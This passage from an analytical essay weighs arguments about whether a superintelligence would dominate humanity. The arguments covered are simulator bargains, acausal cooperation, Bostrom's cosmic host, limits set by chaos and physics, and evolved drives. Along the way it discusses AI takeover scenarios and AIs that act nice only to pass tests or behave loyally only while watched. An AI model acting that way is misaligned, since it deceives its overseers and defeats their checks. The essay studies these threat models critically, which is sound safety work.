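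Thompson briefly considers an AI that does not rely on human inputs. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, although its activities might harm people as pollution does. Following the economist Ronald Coase, he suggests that people might pay it to do less damage, provided that both sides could define and enforce a deal cheaply enough. However, an AI that needs no human labour may still want the land people live on. Unlike zinc that has yet to be produced, land already exists, so people cannot protect it by refusing to produce it. They also could not pay the AI to do less damage if they had nothing it wanted.

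## Whether simulators or distant civilisations would restrain a superintelligence

Even if people on Earth have nothing that a superintelligence wants, someone else might reward it for leaving them alone. A civilisation that runs simulations could reward the AIs inside them for sparing people. The reward could also come from distant civilisations that never meet but can predict each other's behaviour. In either case, the superintelligence would spare people to further its own goals, so it wouldn't need to care about them.

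### The bargain with the simulators

Rolf Nelson suggested a bargain of this kind on an internet message board in 2007, and Bostrom later discussed a version of it. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, works it out in more detail:

1. Some civilisation much like humanity builds a superintelligence that serves it, and comes to control a large part of the universe.
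2. It spends a little of this wealth on simulating many societies that are about to build a superintelligence. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over its world.
3. If such an AI takes over and leaves people free, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, the most it can expect is a server to run on.
4. An AI that takes over the real Earth cannot tell its situation from the simulated ones, which may be far more numerous.
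5. So it spares humanity, giving up one planet for a good chance of ten.

To earn the reward, the AI has to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI. It must then rewrite itself so that it never harms people and lets them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. After that it may conquer everything else. It has to rewrite itself before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real, because the bargain works only while it is unsure.

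A promise alone would not be enough. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word to people who cannot punish it. This objection would not apply to an AI that had removed its own ability to harm people, but Matolcsi admits that the AI would more or less have to solve the alignment problem for itself to do this reliably.

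### When the bet pays

Let *p* be the probability, by the AI's own estimate, that simulators are testing it in this way. Let *R* be the reward for restraint, and *c* what restraint costs if the AI's world is real. If the AI values only what exists outside the simulation, restraint pays when

*pR* > (1 − *p*)*c*

With a reward of ten planets and a cost of one, *p* has to be above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

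Some simulators might instead reward an AI for ruthlessness. If *q* is the probability of a test of that kind, with the same reward, the expected gain from restraint is

*pR* − *qR* − (1 − *p* − *q*)*c*

The following figures are invented, but they show how easily the answer changes.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *R* | *c* | Expected gain (planets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of a friendly test | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | +4.5 |
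| Friendly test unlikely | 0.05 | 0 | 10 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Restraint expensive | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 100 | −45 |
| Friendly tests a little likelier than hostile ones | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Friendly and hostile tests equally likely | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10 | 1 | −0.5 |

Restraint could well require a large sacrifice. The quickest way to settle the universe might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would kill everyone on it. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies out of reach forever, a loss far greater than a reward of ten planets. But three galaxies are only about one part in five billion of what is reachable, and Matolcsi thinks that even with rival aliens expanding towards Earth, a year's delay would lose at most one part in a hundred million. The simulators could offer one part in ten million,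 which would again make the reward ten times the loss and return the threshold for *p* to 1/11.

Hostile tests are harder to deal with, because a bigger reward doesn't help if whoever runs the hostile tests can offer it too. Soares, who wrote an essay against such hopes, asks why simulators would not reward an AI for being very good at achieving its own goals, or for filling the universe with tiny corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that humanity's descendants have an especially good reason to simulate Earth at this moment in its history. He also hopes that an AI will read his essay and take it as evidence that people would run the tests.

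That is some reason to think that friendly tests are likelier than any other particular kind, but Matolcsi describes a plausible rival. An AI that cared about its own survival could conquer the universe, run many simulations of its own youth, and grant lasting success to every copy. A young AI that expected this would have a reason to keep power. Whether it should restrain itself instead depends on how many simulations of each kind there are, and nobody knows how to compare those numbers. Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, has the same weakness, since a different god might reward disbelief.

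Soares also doubts that there are enough successful civilisations to make an adequate offer. An estimate that humanity has a 20 per cent chance of controlling its AI describes a person's uncertainty. It doesn't imply that humanity succeeds in 20 per cent of the branches into which, on one interpretation of quantum physics, the world keeps dividing. If failure is already nearly settled, success might require 75 lucky quantum coin tosses in a row, a chance of about 1 in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The rare survivors could then hardly secure a single star for everyone else, even if they gave up all they had. Matolcsi answers that the civilisations making the offer need not have branched off today. They could have diverged from ours 200 years ago, provided they were similar enough to think of the same plan. This seems right, and it means Soares's figure is much too low, though it doesn't give us a better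 one.

The AI might also discover that its world is real. Soares points out that reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run, and that it may be very hard to fake a real stock market's response to superintelligent trading. This is a serious problem for tests that present-day humans might run. *time to think about asi constitutions* describes a 2018 suggestion by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that people simulate possible AI civilisations, test them for "niceness" and hand control to the nicest. An AI that recognised the simulation could act nice to pass the test, and language models already often suspect that they are being tested. Matolcsi's simulators could fool an AI much more easily, because they are vastly more advanced than the young AI and can tamper with its senses and even its reasoning.

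### What the bargain would buy

Even if the bet works, it does not prevent domination, because the AI takes over first and seeks its reward afterwards. Matolcsi would deduct planets from its reward in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over. But he accepts that losing a few planets would not deter an AI in a hurry if destroying a country made it more likely to win the race for the universe. The survivors would then live under a guardian they could not remove, which would intervene whenever they seemed about to destroy themselves.

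Matolcsi proposes a better deal for an AI that wants only to survive or to finish some limited task. If it hands power to a successor that shares human values, the simulators guarantee its survival. If it keeps power but leaves people alone, its chance of survival is 50 per cent. If it harms people needlessly, its chance is at most 25 per cent. Such an AI gains little from owning the universe, so it might well accept and give up its power over people. A paperclip maximiser would not accept, because it could turn every galaxy into more paperclips.

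The simulators could not reward some AIs. Matolcsi gives the example of an AI whose goals concern the people in its own world, where achieving those goals would take away their freedom. An AI that wanted domination for its own sake would be such a case. He hopes to offer such an AI something else that it wants, but accepts that there may be no acceptable compromise.

### Cooperation without contact

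Distant civilisations might influence a superintelligence without simulating it, if agents that never communicate can still cooperate. Suppose two exact copies of one person play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Each gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But the copies reason identically, so they will either both cooperate or both betray. Many people conclude that each should cooperate, although decision theorists disagree about this. The cooperation is called acausal because neither player's choice causes the other's.

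Civilisations could trade on the same principle. Suppose one cares about animals and another, too far away to reach, cares about beautiful paperclips. Each could produce a little of what the other values if it had good reason to think the other would do so only for a partner that did the same.

Soares accepts this kind of reasoning but denies that it makes an AI friendly. An agent cooperates with its copy because doing so gets it more of what it wants. It would betray a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock stays the same whatever the agent does. Soares thinks humanity is like the rock. People who don't understand an AI's mind will release it whether or not it would repay them later, so it gains nothing by repaying. Anyone who could read its mind well enough to be sure of repayment could probably build a benevolent AI instead.

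He also rejects a plan in which people ask the AI for half the universe and spend part of that half on simulations that reward it. The AI would do better to refuse and keep the whole universe, because agreeing would leave it with half plus a reward of perhaps 1 per cent, or 0.51 of the universe. Matolcsi's version avoids both objections. Civilisations that never lost control provide the reward, so it doesn't come from resources the AI could have kept, and their superintelligent helpers can check what a simulated AI does.

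Matolcsi also asks for much less. Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the sunlight reaching Earth is worth about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the income of an AI that has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the same share as about $77 out of $170 billion. He argues that the very rich don't give away $77 merely because they can afford to. The small size of the loss helps only if someone compensates the AI for it, or if the AI cares about people at least slightly.

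One commenter on Soares's essay thinks it fairly likely that one of these conditions holds, and that an AI would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. This reply is fair, because much of the essay is about getting half the universe, and Soares agrees that a star or an asteroid would be easier to get. Soares also suggests that an AI might scan human brains in case friendly aliens later wanted to buy the scans. The people could then live again in the aliens' territory, though the AI would have killed them first. A bargain for a small share of the AI's resources might therefore save lives, but the AI would still control everything else.

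### Norms that need no messenger

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, expects civilisations to agree on shared norms more readily than on individual trades, an idea he calls acausal normalcy. Acausal trade is usually described as one civilisation simulating another, which simulates the first, and so on without end, but Critch replaces the simulations with proofs.

Let *x* mean "everyone cooperates" and □*x* mean "it is provable that *x*". Suppose that every civilisation has the policy of cooperating if it can prove that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation. Together, their policies guarantee □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. A result called Payor's lemma shows that they will then cooperate:

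1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), by elementary logic.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because line 1 is provable, so a proof of *x* gives a proof of what follows from it.
3. □*x* → *x*, from line 2 and the policies.
4. □(□*x* → *x*), because line 3 is now proved.
5. *x*, from line 4 and the policies.

The reasoning ends after a few lines, so no civilisation has to simulate another. But it assumes that the civilisations already have the policy. A paperclip maximiser would adopt the policy only if it expected that doing so would produce more paperclips.

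The rest of Critch's case is less formal. He argues that working out what most civilisations would accept takes less effort than bargaining with each of them, and can earn the goodwill of many at once. The most likely norms are ones that very different minds would all notice. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as skin, fences and national borders, which nobody should cross without the consent of whoever is on the other side. He thinks moral philosophers have long been looking for norms like this.

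An AI that followed such a norm towards humans could not become even a kind guardian without their consent. In this respect Critch's norms would achieve more than Matolcsi's bargain. But Critch strongly suspects that the norms are "not so compelling that AI technologies would automatically discover and obey them", and he points out that humans often break them. He also says that his argument is not a full solution to AI safety.

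A commenter also argues that if most civilisations lose control of their AIs, most of the parties to any cosmic agreement may be uncontrolled AIs. These AIs might well agree to respect one another's borders, but they would have no obvious reason to protect the species that built them.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, draws a practical conclusion from similar ideas. The paper is a draft in outline form, and its main steps are these:

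1. There is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods.
2. The host may care about places that it does not control.
3. It can influence them indirectly, by making its own conduct depend on how it expects those who live there to behave.
4. Its members may share norms.
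5. People would have moral and self-interested reasons to respect these norms.
6. So people should design any superintelligence to be a good cosmic citizen, one that is cooperative, modest and respectful of the host's norms.

Bostrom compares humanity to a traveller sharing a sleeping compartment with several people who want the window open. The traveller may be strong enough to close it but still has reason to respect their wishes.

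He expects a superintelligence to recognise the reasons for respecting cosmic norms. He thinks it would probably comply to the extent that these reasons are self-interested, but to the extent that they are moral, it might comply only if it already had moral motives, which raises the problem of the amoralist again. He adds that some of the self-interested reasons may depend on uncertainty that later goes away, the same weakness that leads Matolcsi to demand that the AI rewrite itself early.

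Bostrom does not claim that the norms would favour humans. He warns that it may be objectionable to promote only the welfare of humans and other earthly beings, or to insist that human norms prevail. He suggests several ways the host might weigh different interests, including one vote per person, one vote per unit of free energy, and extra votes for more powerful civilisations. Under the last two schemes, humanity would count for almost nothing beside its own superintelligence. A superintelligence that obeyed the host's norms perfectly might take control of Earth because the host preferred it.

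### The 2026 analysis and its tests

In March 2026, the forum writer ukc10014 published an analysis of the cosmic host that presents Bostrom's case as a series of five assumptions: advanced civilisations are rational in some useful sense; at least some of them can coordinate over vast distances; they have stable preferences about the universe at large; some of those preferences give others a moral or practical reason to comply; and a superintelligence can discover those preferences.

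Each step relies on the ones before it. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be about 17 per cent. Even if all five were true, the norms would protect people from domination only if they forbade it and the superintelligence obeyed them.

The analysis gives reasons to doubt several steps of the argument. Human thinking may be an accident of one evolutionary history, and alien minds may be too different to predict one another. Some civilisations might hide, lose interest in outsiders or sleep for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. The writer also distinguishes a norm, which several parties uphold because each expects the others to, from a rule that exists only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort. Imposing such a rule is domination, and much of what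 humans received from a cosmic host could be imposed in this way.

The same writer tested how language models respond to these ideas and reports the results in *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* (2026). "ECL" stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, a form of acausal cooperation between agents that reason alike. For each of 30 moral dilemmas, the models chose between answers that favoured human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the preferences of the cosmic host. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the dilemmas were designed so that cosmic reasoning and ordinary AI alignment would lead to different answers.

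Without special instructions, Gemini 3 Pro put the cosmic answer first 18 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for Claude Opus models and 0 to 11 per cent for GPT models. The writer then gave the models principles that treated the cosmic host as 90 per cent likely to exist. Gemini's share rose by 17 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.6's rose by only 3. Gemini's share rose more, by 25 points, when the principles left out aliens and simulations but kept the abstract reasoning about policies. This suggests that Gemini was responding to more than the science-fiction vocabulary, although these principles also left out a strict rule about preventing suffering, which had discouraged some cosmic answers.

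The samples were small, usually three runs per model, and language models wrote the dilemmas, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and myth. Still, the low starting figures count slightly against the idea that AI systems drift towards cosmic norms on their own. In a separate conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy told to be more sympathetic to the cosmic host had essentially given up its position by about the twenty-fourth turn. A higher cosmic score wouldn't necessarily reassure anyone worried about domination, because in these dilemmas the cosmic answer competes with human welfare.

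### The empty sky

Astronomers have found no sign of aliens rebuilding stars or galaxies. If superintelligences commonly arise and usually seize all the resources they can, the effects should be visible somewhere, so the lack of such signs might seem to show that superintelligences restrain themselves.

An empty sky is evidence against a universe full of visible conquerors, but it fits several other possibilities equally well. Suppose someone starts with a 40 per cent probability that advanced civilisations are extremely rare, 20 per cent that they are common but restrained, and 40 per cent that they are common and expansionist. If an empty sky rules out the last possibility and would be certain under the other two, their probabilities rise to 67 and 33 per cent. Restraint has become more likely, but it remains half as likely as rarity.

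The starting figure for restraint should perhaps be lower, because a single expansionist civilisation could fill the sky with its structures. Restraint explains the silence only if almost every civilisation practises it, including every breakaway group able to launch its own probes, whereas rarity requires only that some step towards intelligent life, such as the origin of complex cells or of language, is very improbable.

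Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expansionist aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, they would already have conquered Earth and nobody here would be looking for them. Others may have set out too recently for their light to have reached Earth. Civilisations might also destroy themselves before they build a superintelligence, or hide from one another out of fear.

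Even if superintelligences stay on their home planets, they may still dominate their makers. An AI could rule one planet for a billion years without building anything that a telescope on Earth could detect.

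## Whether physical and computational limits put domination out of reach

The arguments from morality, empathy, cooperation and cosmic bargains concern what a superintelligence would want, while those from physical and computational limits concern what it could do, whatever its goals.

An agent's absolute power is how much of what is physically possible it can bring about, and its relative power is how far it can get its way when others resist. Domination depends on relative power, so an employer can dominate a worker without being able to forecast next month's weather. The laws of physics limit everyone's absolute power, but they prevent domination only if they also stop a superintelligence from having a lasting advantage over people.

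In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro met the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in Peru. Pizarro had 168 men, while Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. The Spaniards ambushed the emperor's party and captured him, and Spain went on to rule Peru until the 1820s. But civil war and probably smallpox had already weakened the empire, many of its subject peoples joined the Spaniards, and some Incas held out until 1572. We can't infer from this case how easily a superintelligence would win, but it does show that a conqueror can succeed without superior numbers.

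### The speed of light

No signal travels faster than light. A signal takes at least 0.07 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Crossing the galaxy takes about 100,000 years. This is a serious obstacle to governing a galaxy from one place, because a central government would learn of most rebellions thousands of years after they began.

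On Earth, signal delay matters only to a very fast mind. If a superintelligence thought a million times faster than a person, a signal's round trip to the far side of the planet would feel like 37 hours. Its parts on different continents would have to make many decisions without consulting one another. But people face the same delay and also think far more slowly. A royal order took months to reach Lima from Madrid, yet Spain held Peru for nearly three centuries. The delay let colonial officials ignore the king, but this did little to help the people they ruled.

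### Chaos

Small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so they eventually spoil any detailed forecast, however intelligent the forecaster. Some uncertainty is unavoidable because no real measurement is perfect and quantum physics guarantees uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* to answer the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knew the state of everything and could therefore foresee the whole future.

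Suppose the error in a weather forecast starts at size *e*, doubles every day, and makes the forecast useless once it reaches size *L*. The forecast then lasts *T* days, where *e* × 2<sup>*T*</sup> = *L*, so

*T* = log<sub>2</sub>(*L*/*e*)

Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds log<sub>2</sub>(1,000), or about ten days. Measuring a million times more precisely adds only about twenty.

Errors in real weather forecasts do not double at a constant rate. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, found that errors in their corrected forecasts doubled in about a day at first, then every 5.8 days. At the slower rate, a thousandfold improvement in precision would add 58 days. The actual gain would be smaller than this formula suggests, because very small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than larger ones. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate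 that starting with a tenth of today's error would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. They achieved some skill beyond 30 days, but only by using the weather that actually followed to correct the starting conditions. Nobody knows whether a forecaster could find those corrections in advance.

Chaos rules out some scenarios of AI catastrophe. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that is too intricate for any human to follow and ends with factories able to kill everyone. No mind could plan such a chain, because a chaotic process would make one of the steps unpredictable. Parts of the human brain also behave chaotically, often on timescales of less than a second, so a superintelligence probably couldn't work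 out exactly how to manipulate someone by running a perfect copy of that person's brain.

However, an agent can often control what it can't forecast. Pizarro could not predict what Atahualpa would do at Cajamarca, so he hid his men around the square and waited. AI Impacts compares three games. Almost anyone can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so greater intelligence brings no advantage. In chess, computers are far better than people. In pinball, nobody can predict the ball after a few bounces, but a good player keeps it away from the most chaotic parts of the table and reacts quickly. A superintelligence could dominate people if enough of their contests resembled chess, or if it reacted much faster in those that resembled pinball.

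A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* finds it mildly reassuring that steering a chaotic system takes repeated corrections. If an AI had to keep adjusting its influence over someone, a retreat into nature might clear that person's mind. But this works only for people who are free to leave, and the AI would have a reason to stop them. AI Impacts observes that any planner benefits from making the world less chaotic, and that planned forests and cities tend to be simpler than those that grow by themselves. A ruler that found people hard to predict might give them fewer choices.

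Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* makes a better argument from chaos, because the argument concerns relative power. They expect AI to surpass people in fields such as engineering and hacking, but think that extra intelligence helps less and less with long-range strategy in an unpredictable world. An AI with long-term plans would then have no decisive advantage over people assisted by AIs that have only short-term goals. As evidence, they cite the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Those who became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of large companies and 0.6 for mayors.

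AI Impacts replies that leaders may need charisma as well as intelligence, which would also explain the scores. It doubts that people with narrow AI tools could keep up, because people do badly at many tasks that aren't inherently unpredictable. The scores also come from a narrow range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about minds far outside it. A conqueror may not need a long-range strategy. Pizarro captured Atahualpa in an afternoon, and an AI that was much better at hacking or weapons design might likewise need only a brief opportunity. Barak and Edelman's proposal would still make such opportunities rarer if the AIs helping people stayed loyal to them.

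*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) disputes an earlier step in the takeover scenario, in which an AI rapidly improves its predictions by rewriting its own code. Benthall concludes that an agent can't easily improve its predictions this way without outside help. This is a reason to expect slower progress, since better code can't supply missing measurements. But an AI could also build instruments, run experiments or persuade people to share data, and to dominate it would only need to predict better than its opponents.

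### Processes without a shortcut

Computational irreducibility would limit prediction even if measurements were perfect. A process is irreducible if the fastest way to find out what it will do is to run it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram's favourite example is Rule 30, which starts with a row of black and white cells and produces each new row from the last by a simple rule. The pattern looks random, and nobody has found a way to work out the millionth row without doing essentially all the work of producing the earlier ones.

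If human society is irreducible, a superintelligence couldn't calculate its whole future in advance. It might also be unable to foresee what its own successors would do, which could make it cautious about building them. But the overall behavior of an irreducible system is often predictable. Engineers can predict the pressure at which a boiler will burst without tracking every molecule in it. Someone can also control an outcome without predicting the process that leads to it. A jailer can keep prisoners in their cells overnight without knowing what they will think about.

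### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith draw a much stronger conclusion from complexity. They argue that a superintelligence can't exist at all. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, reason roughly as follows:

1. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
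2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, meaning one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed range of possible states.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So no machine can be as intelligent as a person.

They regard such a machine as impossible in the way that a perpetual motion machine is.

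*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) explains the third premise through ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time matches the average over many cases. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal chances. The average amount of money across many players grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. Machine learning relies on new cases resembling the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing cases that don't, so good results on past data don't guarantee good results in the future.

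The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a machine will fail. People have no guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond adequately to new situations without preparation. They also accept that the brain is entirely physical. At least one kind of physical system therefore has this ability, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model. The first premise looks especially weak, because engineers often match a natural ability by other means, as they did when they built aeroplanes that don't flap their wings. The second premise is also too demanding. A woman can't predict what her identical twin will say next, but she can hold a conversation as well as her twin can. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) objects that the argument shows at most a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, not a logical one.

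Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine can emulate a mind only partially, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. Weather forecasting has since shown how useful a partial emulation can be. According to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, an earlier estimate was that forecasting from data alone would require about 10<sup>30</sup> years of records. AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures.

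Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute much of this success to the training data leaving out the small, fast movements through which errors spread. They compared versions of one AI model, Pangu-Weather. Forecasts from the version that advances 24 hours at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time behaved more like a real atmosphere, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly point out that AI weather models still struggle with unprecedented extremes. Even so, a model can be very useful without capturing everything about a complex system, and sometimes leaving things out makes it more useful.

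### The predictions in late 2026

The book predicts that machines will never match the general cognitive performance of a crow or master human conversation and social interaction. In 2020, Elon Musk predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) answered, "not by 2025, not ever!" AI did not surpass human intelligence by 2025, but that does not show that it never will.

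The prediction about conversation has done worse. Landgrebe and Smith argue that runaway self-improvement would require an AI to persuade people to help it, which they think no machine could do. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Forecasts from less extreme sceptics are also in doubt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic measures. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that some of that essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will.

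In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith reply that high test scores are poor evidence of intelligence. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. That is a good reason to distrust the test, though Landgrebe and Smith concede that a bad test doesn't show that an ability is absent. They also predict that machines won't cope with sequences of text that were not in their training material. A recent mathematical result is hard to reconcile with this prediction. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an Anthropic model had settled a question about infinite-dimensional spaces with a computer-checked proof. The question had been open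 for decades, so the model could not have seen the answer in training.

AI systems still fail at a lot of ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Proofs and persuasion also do not settle the prediction about crows, because a crow has to find food and avoid danger in a changing physical world.

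A machine could dominate people without matching them at everything, if it was far better at a few decisive things. The Spaniards knew much less than the Incas about farming in the mountains or governing Peru, but their horses, steel weapons and local allies were enough to defeat them.

### Whether any single power can last

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, an essay by Wolf Tivy, argues that no singleton, or single ruler of the world, can be permanent. It would need to keep its values and remain one agent forever, and Tivy thinks neither is possible. A successful ruler changes the world until its ideas no longer fit. He gives the example of liberty in America, a clear ideal in the eighteenth century that has since become ambiguous, partly because it succeeded. A large power also needs specialised parts, such as armies and intelligence agencies, and each develops interests of its own. Once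 the power has no outside enemies, nothing forces these parts to cooperate. They compete and sometimes go to war, which destroys any values that don't help them win.

Tivy adds that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, spent two decades looking for a design that would provably keep its goals and stay unified. They failed, and Tivy suspects that theorems about the limits of self-reference explain why. But an AI could rule for a long time without a proof that it would, and the failure to find a design doesn't show that none exists. Tivy's other evidence comes from human minds and governments, but an AI that governed through copies of itself could inspect their thinking. Even so, copies that did different jobs for long enough might diverge.

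Tivy also concludes that the orthogonality thesis is false, because no mind could stably serve an arbitrary goal. But Bostrom's version of the thesis doesn't require a mind to keep its goal forever, so it allows for a superintelligence that spends a hundred years making paperclips before its goal changes.

Peru shows that divisions among rulers may do little to help their subjects. Pizarro fell out with his partner, Diego de Almagro, and Pizarro's brother Hernando had Almagro executed in 1538. Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541. Another brother, Gonzalo, then led a rebellion whose forces killed the king's viceroy. The conquerors were about as divided as Tivy would predict, but the Incas did not get their country back. Subjects can exploit divisions among their rulers only if they are strong enough or if one faction needs their help.

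Tivy expects competing artificial minds to replace humanity. He writes of artificial general intelligence, "If AGI works, it will cause human extinction."

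## Whether a machine with no urge to dominate would still seek power

If physics allows a superintelligence to dominate, its goals matter a great deal. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people expect it to want power only because they confuse being smart with wanting something. In *We’re told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he compares the fear of robot rule to a fear that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles.

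### The argument from evolved drives

In their *Scientific American* essay, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun trace the impulse to dominate to natural selection. Intelligence finds means to a goal but does not supply the goal, so they think intelligence, like horns, does not create a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. The sexes presumably differ little in intelligence, so this is decent evidence for Zador and LeCun's view. They infer that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Pinker likewise attributes despotism to testosterone-sensitive circuits in humans. But even if machines lack this cause of power-seeking, they may have others.

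Pinker adds that a designed mind could "just as easily" resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat. Such a mind is surely possible, but he gives no argument that it would be as easy to build as a dangerous one.

He also expects a very intelligent machine to interpret its instructions sensibly, because working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence. But his own distinction between being smart and wanting something suggests that a machine could understand what the speaker intends without wanting to do it, just as a tax lawyer who exploits a loophole usually knows what the legislators intended.

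### Natural selection or breeding

The claim that machines have no history of natural selection is also open to dispute. Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) warns that competition could breed selfish AI systems. Its argument relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits help them survive and reproduce. AI systems arguably meet all three, since companies offer different models, build each generation on the last and abandon models that fail.

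Maarten Boudry accepts that AI systems meet these conditions but thinks people do the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine*, he compares AI development to domestication. He expects customers and governments to reject AI systems that turn on their owners, much as passengers' demand for safety made flying safer.

However, Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that human breeders can act only on "external and visible characters", which points to a weakness in the comparison. Passengers can see that a plane has crashed, but customers may be unable to tell a loyal AI from one that behaves loyally only while people are watching, so their choices would favour both.

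Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs might well develop a lust for dominance if people let them compete in a truly Darwinian environment, where the most ruthless survive and reproduce. His example is Robotic Park, an imaginary military project in which millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes them. He sees no sign that anyone will create such an environment soon. The argument from evolved drives therefore applies only as long as people control which systems get copied, which depends on developers rather than on the nature of intelligence.

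### Values that come with intelligence

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by Francis Heylighen, gives a more detailed biological version of the argument. An organism dies unless it keeps taking in food and getting rid of waste. Natural selection has therefore given organisms many mechanisms for evaluating whether situations are good or bad for survival. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Language models have nothing comparable. If the electricity fails, a model stops, and data centre staff have to restore the supply. Heylighen concludes that language models have no wish to survive, compete or rule. He thinks selection for usefulness makes them servile instead, so the real danger is a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions.

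Heylighen then disagrees with Pinker, who treats goals as separate from intelligence. Heylighen thinks the two developed together in living things and cannot be separated in any realistic mind, so he calls the orthogonality thesis highly unrealistic.

His main reason is the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding what to ignore. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible games, too many for any computer to examine. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An intelligent system therefore needs something to direct its attention to the few that matter, and Heylighen argues that values do this. Language models get their values from human writing, in which people mostly defend conduct that their readers will accept. Someone who asks a language model to maximise paperclip production will never be told to use human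 flesh as a raw material, because nothing the model has learned makes this a plausible next step.

By contrast, a machine that judged every step only by the number of paperclips would face too many possibilities to evaluate. To eliminate all obstacles to its plan, it would have to consider every living person, along with hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. Heylighen thinks it "astronomically unlikely" that such a machine could gain the power to exterminate humanity.

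Chess is a counterexample to part of this argument. Programs beat every human player without examining every game, because they can estimate which positions are likely to lead to a win. An intelligent system does need a sense of what matters to its goal, but this need not include any concern for people. A conqueror also doesn't need to remove every obstacle. Pizarro planned to capture the emperor but had no plan for termites or hurricanes.

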